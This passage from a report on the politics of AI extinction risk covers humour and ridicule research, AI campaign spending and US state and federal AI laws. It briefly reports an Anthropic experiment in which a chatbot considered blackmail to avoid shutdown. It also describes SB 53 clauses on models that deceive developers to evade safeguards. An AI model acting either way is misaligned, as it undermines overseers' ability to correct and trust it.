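Janes and Olson also discuss earlier experiments on jokes about groups. People who heard jokes at the expense of lawyers or men didn't think worse of them. In another experiment, people who recited jokes about Newfoundlanders, a frequent target of Canadian humour, then expressed more negative stereotypes about them than people who recited harmless jokes. Calling somebody a "doomer" might similarly affect the speaker's opinions more than the listener's, though nobody seems to have tested this.

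### When people treat a message as just a joke

Robin Nabi and colleagues (2007) studied a different effect of humour. They gave 212 undergraduates monologues by the comedian Bill Maher, and later gave 204 others a funnier or less funny version of a message based on Chris Rock's comedy. Students who found the Maher material funny tended to like him more, read more closely and argue back less, but also to dismiss the message as a joke that wasn't meant to change anyone's mind. The funnier Rock version was no more persuasive than the less funny one at first, but it had gained influence a week later, which psychologists call a sleeper effect.

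The usual explanation of a sleeper effect is that people forget their reason for dismissing a message before they forget the message. Kumkale and Albarracín, in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled many experiments and found that the effect occurs only when the arguments and the reason for dismissing them both make a strong impression at first. The effect is larger when people are able or motivated to think about the message, and when they learn the reason for dismissing it after hearing it, not before.

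Amazon's advertisement meets few of these conditions. It offers no argument that AI is safe, and viewers know from the start that they are watching a comic advertisement. If they remember anything, it could just as well be the garage door coming down on Hemsworth's neck, which would make the advertisement more frightening in memory than it was to watch. Trump's hoax claim is a better candidate for a sleeper effect among people who distrust him, because they might remember the claim and forget that it came from him, but only if it impressed them in the first place.

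### Mocking the believers

The closest experiment to an attack on "doomers" dealt with conspiracy theories. In *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing*, Orosz, Krekó and colleagues (2016) played Hungarians a recording claiming that bankers, Jews and the European Union were secretly exploiting Hungary. They then randomly assigned each person to hear one of four further recordings: a factual rebuttal, mockery of people who believe such things, an appeal to sympathy for the groups accused, or a weather forecast. The analysis covers the 709 people who listened to the end.

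The effects were small. Psychologists often report Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and call a *d* of 0.2 small.

| Recording | Difference from the forecast group (*d*) | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Factual rebuttal | 0.27 | 0.011 |
| Ridicule | 0.20 | 0.059 |
| Sympathy for the targets | 0.10 | 0.333 |

The result for ridicule is inconclusive in this comparison. With about 175 people in each group, an experiment would miss a true effect of 0.20 more than half the time, so the *p*-value of 0.059 is weak evidence that mockery failed. People who heard the mockery became less convinced than they were in their earlier answers, by roughly three points on a scale from 8 to 88. The change after the factual rebuttal was about the same.

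Orosz and colleagues think ridicule works by making listeners want to distance themselves from a foolish group. Their recording mentioned people who believe that lizard men rule the world, for example. But it also pointed out the theory's logical flaws, so the experiment didn't test mockery alone. The researchers measured only the immediate effect.

Later research favours reasoned argument. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes conversations in which an AI system tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories they believed. Their belief usually fell by about 9 or 10 points from a starting level of just over 80. The system did much worse when the researchers told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. The usual fall of 9 or 10 points is large by the standards of this field. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, a systematic review, found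 that most of the successful attempts to put people in a more critical frame of mind had small or very small effects.

*‘I think youtube’s turning me into a flat earther’*, a study based on interviews with former conspiracy believers, also concludes that mockery is ineffective and may make believers defensive. Orosz and colleagues sampled the Hungarian public, many of whom had no strong attachment to the theory, so both results could be right. Ridicule might put onlookers off a theory while making the people it targets hold to it more firmly.

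That distinction matters for AI because hardly anyone builds their identity around fear of extinction, so mockery might work on more people than it does among committed conspiracy believers. But this fear is harder to ridicule than a belief in lizard men, because prominent scientists such as Hinton and Bengio share it. A listener who knows that has less reason to feel foolish for being afraid, and may think less of the person making the joke.

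### The missing test of advertisements

No published experiment appears to have tested whether advertisements that mock fear of AI reduce that fear. To find out, researchers could randomly show people one of four films of equal length:

- Amazon's advertisement as it ran.
- An equally funny Alexa+ advertisement with Hemsworth that doesn't mention any danger.
- A serious explanation of why AI won't try to kill anyone.
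- An advertisement for something unrelated, such as beer.

Comparing the two Alexa+ films would separate the effect of the mockery from the effects of Hemsworth's charm and the product's appeal. Including the serious film would show whether a joke is more or less persuasive than an argument. Researchers should ask about the likelihood of extinction, support for regulation and AI's importance relative to other issues, since a film could change one without the others. To test for jeer pressure, they could also ask some people to state their views in front of strangers and others to answer privately.

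The experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in the share of people who are worried, and about 4,400 to detect a three-point change. Researchers would also need to question the same people again after a week and after several months to detect both fading and any sleeper effect. They would have to recruit more people at the start to allow for dropouts.

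Amazon could run a more realistic version of the experiment on its own streaming service by withholding the advertisement from randomly chosen households and later surveying both groups. Viewers would then see the advertisement as they normally do, often while doing other things, rather than in a survey that has just asked them about human extinction.

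## What turns public opinion into political pressure

Political scientists have studied for decades when politicians can ignore public opinion. Their work suggests that widespread worry about AI will put much less pressure on governments than you would expect from the polls, at least while voters care more about other issues.

### When policy follows opinion

The sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed 30 studies in *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003). Public opinion had some effect on policy in about three-quarters of the cases researchers examined. The effect was stronger on issues that mattered more to the public, and it generally held up when the studies took account of parties and interest groups. Burstein warned against generalising from these results, because researchers mostly study issues prominent enough for pollsters to have asked about them. The public may have much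 less influence on obscure issues.

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, 2014) examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, it compared the views of middle-income people, the views of people near the top (the 90th income percentile) and the positions of major interest groups. The views of middle-income people seemed to matter a good deal when considered alone, but their separate influence was close to zero once the statistical model included the other two groups.

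The main criticism is that the middle and the affluent usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes the government followed. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalysed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that the two groups agreed on about nine proposals in ten. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Gilens and Page accept that ordinary people often get the policies they want, but say this happens because richer people want them too.

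This criticism does not affect another of Gilens and Page's findings, which matters more for AI. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. Majorities as large as those Quinnipiac found for AI safety standards therefore often fail to get the policies they want.

### Small groups and quiet subjects

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a few companies can often outmanoeuvre millions of people. Everyone benefits from a public good such as clean air whether or not they helped to obtain it, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. In a small group, one member may gain enough to justify paying for the whole effort alone.

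People may do nothing even about a danger to their own lives, because each person gets only a tiny share of the benefit of acting. To use invented numbers, suppose that $1 billion of campaigning would cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, and that a voter values her own life at $10 million. If she donates $100, she cuts the risk by one in a billion, which is worth one cent to her but about $3.4 million to all 340 million Americans together. A company has more reason to act. If a safety rule would cost each of five AI companies $100 million, a company that spends $10 million fighting it comes out ahead if this lowers the rule's chance of being adopted by more than ten percentage points.

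Olson's theory fits AI imperfectly, because the people who fear extinction include some very rich donors and well-paid AI researchers, who have also formed a small group.

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines how public attention, or salience, affected managers' influence over hostile takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and in fights over executive pay. Managers usually won when the public wasn't paying attention, because politicians and journalists deferred to their expertise and officials left much of the detail to informal committees. When an issue became prominent, those advantages counted for less and politicians had more to gain by taking on the managers.

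The public now pays attention to some parts of AI policy but not others. Data centres bring people to town meetings, but few voters will ever have a view on how much computing power should trigger an audit, or what counts as a reportable incident. Those details would decide whether a law did anything about loss of control. A legislature could respond to public alarm by passing an AI law and still let the industry write them. The industry is divided, though, and an official who hears only from Meta gets different advice from one who also hears from Anthropic.

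### Why a minority's doubts can delay action

A politician has to consider which voters would change sides over an issue. Suppose 70% of voters want strict AI rules and 20% oppose them. If 1% of the supporters and 5% of the opponents would switch their votes over the rules, backing them gains 0.7% of the electorate and loses 1%, a net loss despite majority support. If 2% of the supporters would switch instead, the gain rises to 1.4% and backing the rules wins votes overall. A small rise in salience can therefore matter more than a large rise in agreement.

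Doubters also have an advantage because they are defending inaction. Supporters of a US bill must get it through committee, both chambers and the president, and 41 of 100 senators can usually block a vote on it. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that only a quarter of adults were unconcerned about AI threatening human survival, but that minority can have a lot of influence if it is concentrated in the party that controls one of those stages.

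Public disagreement among experts also gives officials an excuse. A minister who delays can point to LeCun or Huang and say that the science is unsettled, which is true, but not enough on its own to justify delay. Waiting makes sense if better evidence will arrive before the harm does and mistakes can be corrected afterwards. People who fear extinction say these conditions don't hold.

Voters rarely reward prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that US voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. A politician who prevented an AI catastrophe would find it even harder to claim credit, since nobody could be sure that it would have happened.

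John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains how governments sometimes act despite all this. Kingdon interviewed people working on health and transport policy in Washington and concluded that three things have to coincide: a problem that officials take seriously, a workable proposal, and favourable politics. A disaster or an election can open a "policy window", but it soon closes as attention moves on. Campaigners therefore do best if they prepare a proposal beforehand.

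In September 2026 the first two were arguably in place. The Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation had supplied a problem, and Amodei and others had proposals. The politics were much less favourable, as the president called the danger a hoax and Congress was busy campaigning. The November election changed the membership of Congress, but the new members don't take their seats until January 2027, when people may be worrying about something else. Kingdon's theory explains such moments afterwards better than it predicts them, so it can't predict whether this window will stay open long enough.

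### Who paid for what

Much of the money in AI politics goes through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. They must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and preemption, meaning a national rule that overrides state AI laws.

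Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), an FEC filing, lists $50.1 million in contributions between August and December 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, which the filing attributes equally to co-founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each, and the AI company Perplexity gave the remaining $100,000. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tally based on later filings, lists another $25 million from Andreessen and Horowitz in February 2026. By December the network had raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million on 50 races.

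Public First, the main network on the other side, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to its non-profit parent, Public First Action, in February 2026. Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy (WYSU, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. That restriction may not achieve much, because a gift that pays for other work can free up money for campaigning.

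Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that Anthropic employees also gave directly, contributing about $3.2 million of the $4.9 million that one of the network's committees had raised by the end of September. Their contributions included $1 million from Amodei and $400,000 from Jan Leike.

Meta has concentrated on state politics. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* describes four committees, including one for Republicans and one for Democrats, which began by spending in Texas and Illinois. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that one of the committees had spent more than $1.2 million on state primaries in Texas, where Meta is building data centres. Meta set aside the $65 million, but the committees may not have spent all of it. ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project*, a page of filings for the Republican committee, shows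 $2.8 million raised and $1.4 million spent.

| Network | Main known backers | Aim | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen and Horowitz ($50 million), the Brockmans ($25 million) | Light regulation and preemption | $80.8 million in filings |
| Meta's four committees | Meta | Electing state politicians friendly to AI | $65 million set aside |
| Public First | Anthropic ($20 million to the parent non-profit), Anthropic staff | Stronger safeguards | $12.9 million raised by its super PACs; the parent says it has over $80 million |

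The filings leave a lot out. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Leading the Future and its affiliates said in April that they had raised more than $140 million, far more than the filings show even now. Some of the difference may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated non-profit that does not have to name its donors. Public First Action does not have to name its donors either. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports the group's total, but Citation Needed notes that Anthropic is the only backer whose contribution is public.

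Filings can also obscure where money went. In May the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter election-finance rules, asked the FEC to investigate two Leading the Future committees. The center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) accuses the committees of paying suppliers through shell companies.

These records partly support Bores's charge that technology companies say one thing in public and pay for another. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to fund a campaign for lighter rules, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, has signed warnings about extinction. But the Brockmans gave their own money in September 2025, a year before Altman endorsed a slower pace. Anthropic's staff have given money to support the rules their company says it wants, which is consistent with either sincere belief or an attempt at regulatory capture.

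### The fight over Alex Bores

Before running for Congress in Manhattan, Bores co-wrote New York State's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, while Public First spent about $15 million for him. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in total, making it the most expensive House primary of the election cycle.

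Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and Fortune (2026) reports that he later pledged the same AI agenda as Bores. Leading the Future had defeated its target but had not gained a friendlier member of Congress. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune that Public First had also missed its goal of being able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation.

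Supporters of regulation argue that the attacks helped Bores. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes one, Calvin, as saying that the backlash brought Bores "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". It may have, but the $15 million spent on his behalf probably helped too, and there is no way to tell how much each contributed. The result is also very weak evidence of what Manhattan's Democrats think of AI, because two of the leading candidates supported the same law.

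The attack could still have had an effect if it frightened other politicians. But an article on the advocacy group Encode's website cites an anonymous source familiar with Leading the Future's strategy as saying the network was unlikely to attack another candidate on that scale. If politicians believe this, they have less reason to fear a similar attack.

### The midterms

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats during the cycle, most of it before the autumn. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash across its network at that point. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a consumer group, thinks the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". They may also have been saving money for the next Congress.

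The table shows some of the closer races they did enter. The sums come from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group outside the two main networks.

| Race | Group and approximate spending | What it paid for | Did its side win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, $4.8 million | Support for Darline Graham (Republican) | No |
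| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future, $590,000 | Support for Aaron Flint (Republican) | No |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future, $260,000 | Support for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Yes |
| Florida, 25th District | Public First, $857,000 | Support for Scott Singer (Republican) | No |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First, $600,000 | Opposition to Gabe Evans (Republican) | Yes |
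| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $274,000 | Support for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Yes |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $1 million | Support for Mike Rogers (Republican) | No |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | Support for Susan Collins (Republican) | No |

Democrats won every race in the table in which they ran (Ricketts beat an independent). Party explains these results better than AI does. Rogers had called for slowing AI down and lost, and Public First backed both winners and losers. The results therefore don't show whether voters were for or against AI safety.

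The Nation (2026) reported in March that the AI groups were broadcasting large numbers of advertisements that didn't mention AI. Leaving AI out makes sense if the aim is to elect a friendly candidate, because voters who dislike AI might turn against a candidate they associate with it. It also keeps the subject quiet, in Culpepper's sense. Some advertisements did mention AI, such as one in Kansas that promoted it and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit.

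Opponents could make the connection for them. In South Carolina the Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won by about four points. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same night. Those votes are much better evidence of what people think than Andrews's win, because they were directly about data centres. However, they are evidence about land, water and electricity bills, and someone can vote against a data centre without thinking about human extinction.

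In June, Kelsey Piper had predicted trouble for Leading the Future. The network copied Fairshake, a group of super PACs that the cryptocurrency industry used to punish hostile politicians in 2024. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, argues that Fairshake's strategy worked because few voters cared about cryptocurrency, whereas Americans are beginning to care intensely about AI. Her argument fits the theory well, but the November results complicate it. Fairshake also lost badly, and failed in a $64 million campaign to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, although voters had shown no sign of caring more about cryptocurrency. A good year for Democrats would explain both networks' failures.

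### Why a win rate does not measure influence

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman said its network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. By White's (2026) count in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Fairshake had spent about half of its $154.5 million backing candidates who lost.

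A group that spends money on elections can have a high win rate without changing any votes. If it backs 90 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and ten who each have a 50% chance, it should expect about 93 of them to win even if it spends nothing. To measure the group's effect on elections, an analyst would need to know how much its spending raised each candidate's chances.

Campaign contact often has only a tiny effect on whom people vote for. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined dozens of field experiments, and their best estimate of the effect in general elections was zero. Most voters already know which party they prefer. Primaries are different because all the candidates belong to one party, which may be why the AI groups spent so much on them.

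Political spending can also bring influence without changing who wins an election. A donation to a safe incumbent doesn't win an extra seat, but it may get the donor's calls returned. A politician who saw $8 million spent on attacks against Bores might drop an AI bill without anyone spending money against her, and a win rate wouldn't include that effect. White points out that much of the cryptocurrency groups' leverage depended on lawmakers fearing them, so public losses can reduce their influence even over politicians they never opposed.

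A better test would compare how legislators vote on AI before and after a group spends on their races, and whether similar legislators who got nothing changed their votes too. Even this could mislead, because groups choose politicians who already agree with them. The new Congress has not cast any votes yet. Stan reports that Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

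### Lobbying

Companies whose preferred candidates lose can still lobby the winners. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists and nearly 170% more than three years earlier. The Reform Compass' *Paying for Power* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI together hired 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026. The two counts can't show a trend, because the first covers every organisation for a year and the second covers six companies for three months.

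Most of these lobbyists probably never discuss extinction. Banks, hospitals and film studios all have an interest in AI rules, and some lobbyists want stricter ones. The number of lobbyists matters because lobbying works well on issues that get little public attention. A voter in Ohio can vote against a senator for supporting a data centre, but she is unlikely to hear about a meeting where a lobbyist got one definition in a bill changed.

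### Paying for attention

Safety campaigners have responded by trying to draw more public attention to AI risk. For about a decade, their donors mostly paid for research and for efforts to persuade elite institutions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The donors now also pay people who already have large online audiences.

ControlAI, a British non-profit, has reached far more people through established creators than through its own YouTube channel. The videos on its channel had received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with an established creator got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. At that rate, the institute would take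 nearly seven years to spend as much as Leading the Future spent against Bores.

Another scheme, the Frame Fellowship, supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they made dealt with AI's effects on society. They could cover jobs instead of catastrophe. Janet Oganah, whose TikTok audience is mostly women, posts mainly about work. Messages about extinction did badly in Trippenbach and colleagues' tests, so this may be a better way to reach new people, but it would raise the salience of AI in general more than that of existential risk.

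View counts show only that people started watching. Even Hank Green, who hosts SciShow and took ControlAI's sponsorship, says he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". The competition for clicks can also reward exaggeration. Drew Spartz's video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid being shut down flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Sceptics who think the danger is hype could cite this as an example.

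The industry's side also pays creators. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that Build American AI was preparing a multimillion-dollar campaign for national rules in place of state ones. *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, cites a WIRED investigation that found undisclosed influencer advertisements in Build American AI's campaign on TikTok and Instagram.

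Paid videos from both sides may cancel out in their effect on people's beliefs about AI but still make people think about it more often. That would help the safety campaigners more than their opponents, because most of the public already agrees with the campaigners about regulation but does not see the issue as a priority. ControlAI could test whether the videos help by asking some creators' audiences to name the country's most important problems before a sponsored episode and again several months after it. It could then compare their answers with those of similar audiences who saw no such episode.

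## How lawmakers and governments have responded

A law that follows a public outcry isn't always a response to it. To tell whether it is, you need to know what people wanted, how closely they were following the issue, who argued that the danger was unreal or exaggerated, how the bill's text changed, and what else could explain the change. Most AI bills also fail regardless of public opinion. The Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, found that only 9.5% of the 2025 state bills affecting how private companies develop or use AI passed, according to Pluribus News.

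### California vetoes one bill and signs another

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a weapon made with AI's help or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

Polls of Californians on SB 1047 gave different results depending on who asked. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, polled them three times that summer and found support rising from 59% to 70%. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against after warning respondents of fines for start-ups and jobs leaving the state. The gap suggests that many respondents knew little about the bill beyond what the pollster had just told them.

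Some opponents doubted the danger, and others thought it should not be the priority. LeCun dismissed the existential risk behind the bill as an illusion. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, complained that the bill concentrated on hypothetical risks and neglected demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed it, while Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, and after Wiener made several of them in August, it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Those changes removed a proposed state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred, so industry had weakened the bill before it reached the governor.

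Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Earlier that month he had publicly contrasted demonstrable risks with hypothetical ones, which is closer to Lofgren's argument than to LeCun's. He also signed 17 other AI bills within about a month, on subjects such as deepfakes.

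Newsom had other reasons to hesitate. The technology industry is a large source of California's tax revenue, and senior Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi had opposed the bill. Nobody outside his office can say how much each reason mattered, but the polls did not outweigh them. Voters were barely following the bill, so he had little to fear from them.

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill. The group recommended more disclosure by developers, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, largely on that advice, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

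| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous models** | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| **Safety plan** | Developer must write one and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Developer must publish one and follow it |
| **Outside audits** | Every year from 2026 | None |
| **Shutdown** | Developer must be able to shut a model down completely | No such rule |
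| **Reporting serious incidents** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| **Largest fine** | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047's maximum fine for a first violation would have been about $10 million for the cheapest model it covered, ten times the maximum in SB 53. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and the other leading developers fought it much less than they had fought SB 1047. They had less reason to, because most of them already published safety plans of roughly the kind SB 53 required.

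Concern about loss of control influenced the wording of SB 53. A developer must report an incident if it loses control of a model and someone is hurt, or if a model deceives the developer to get around its safeguards in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Someone worried only about fraud and bias would have had little reason to include these clauses. There is little sign that voters demanded them, and they became law because Wiener and the groups advising him cared about loss of control and because the final version required much less of the companies.

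California took up outside checks on AI again in 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 9 September Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up state systems to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. Coxon had resigned the day before, but the legislature had finished its session in August, so his warning can't have influenced the bills, though the Hugging Face attack in July might have.

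In the same month, Newsom signed 13 bills on children's safety online, seven on data centres' use of energy and water, and 13 more AI bills, including one that bars employers from relying on AI alone to discipline or dismiss workers. Far more of the new laws dealt with children, utilities and jobs than with catastrophic risk. The number of laws is a crude measure, though, since one strict law on frontier models could matter more than a dozen narrow ones.

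### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, large majorities in New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes. Like SB 1047, the bill prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that.

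Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. She had first proposed replacing most of its text with that of California's law. The compromise dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, a tenth of the original amounts. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's, and added an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

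Supporters cited polls in which more than 80% of New Yorkers backed the bill, but as in California, there was little evidence that many people were following it. The companies and investors who lobbied against the bill mostly argued that a state law would burden innovation and that rules should be national. Leading the Future announced in November that Bores would be its first target. Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws about a week before Hochul acted on the bill.

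Any of these could have weakened the bill, and so could a wish to have the same rules in the two states where most large developers do business. The final text is close to California's, which fits that last explanation well. Concern about catastrophe led to the bill, but it was not enough to preserve the strongest clause once the governor was bargaining with the industry over details few voters knew about.

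### The 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill by a single vote. The bill contained a ten-year block on state AI laws, and the Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene later admitted she had voted for it without knowing the block was there. Because the block was in a budget bill, the Senate could pass it with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the block so that states would lose access to some broadband money if they regulated AI.

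In a YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, 57% of voters opposed the block and 19% supported it. Most of the country's state attorneys general also opposed it, as did 17 Republican governors, who dislike Congress overriding their laws. Amodei argued against it in The New York Times, calling a ten-year moratorium far too blunt when AI was advancing so quickly.

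Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee decided the outcome. Her state had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and she had long campaigned for children's safety online. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version of the block with exemptions for both subjects, but she then withdrew from the agreement, saying that the block could still let technology companies exploit children, artists and conservatives. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment removing it.

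The vote to remove Cruz's preemption provision shows that it lacked a majority in that form, but not that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI. Cruz and other senators who had supported the provision voted to remove it because they had already lost. Republicans held 53 seats and needed 50 votes plus the vice president's to keep it, so four defections were enough to defeat it.

Supporters of the block warned of a confusing patchwork of state laws and of losing to China, and seldom argued that fears of extinction were foolish. Opponents rarely mentioned extinction either, and the concessions that Cruz offered dealt with children and artists. Concerns about states' rights and children's safety almost entirely decided the outcome, but it also protected the laws on catastrophic risk that California and New York passed later that year.

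### Later attempts at preemption

Cruz was still interested in a moratorium that autumn, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025). Common Dreams reports that a House Republican, Michael Baumgartner, introduced a temporary one in September. The same article describes a poll in which 74% of Republicans, and 81% of Democrats and independents, thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy. That helps explain why a moratorium kept failing in Congress even when Republicans controlled both chambers.

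In December 2025 Republican leaders failed to get a block into the annual defence bill. According to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the version Congress passed covered military and intelligence uses of AI, and a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children.

Trump then acted without Congress. In an order on 11 December, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, presents the order as part of an effort to override local control for the sake of data centres. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so its main effect was to make states consider the cost of a lawsuit. Trump also called for national legislation that would spare state laws on children's safety.

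In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the next attempt, a 269-page draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, require audits of the leading developers twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Republicans were also divided. The Miami Herald reported that Steve Scalise, their leader in the House, supported preempting state laws but looked to a different committee to write the legislation.

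By December 2026, the three most serious bills in Congress all left stronger state laws in place. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". It may be less remarkable than that, since Democrats wrote almost all of the legislation after winning both chambers in November. They will need Republican votes, and those Republicans may still demand preemption of state laws in return.

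### Washington after the September warnings

The Trump administration had begun to act before the alarm of September 2026. On 2 June the president signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their frontier models before release. Cameron (2026) called it a drastic change in the administration's stance. The process was voluntary and concerned national security risks (Williams, *Trump's new AI executive order*, 2026). Lawmakers were also hearing from voters that summer, but mostly about jobs, local communities and national security, according to PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026).

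In the Senate, Cruz was already negotiating a bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Reuters described the draft on 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers would have a duty to design their most capable models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and that the government could block a release, subject to appeal in a federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

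Cruz said the talks concerned biological and nuclear threats, which leaves out an AI system acting by itself. He had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on children's safety. This is a rare documented case of one AI concern displacing another on a legislature's agenda. A present harm displaced a catastrophic one, the reverse of what critics of extinction warnings complain about.

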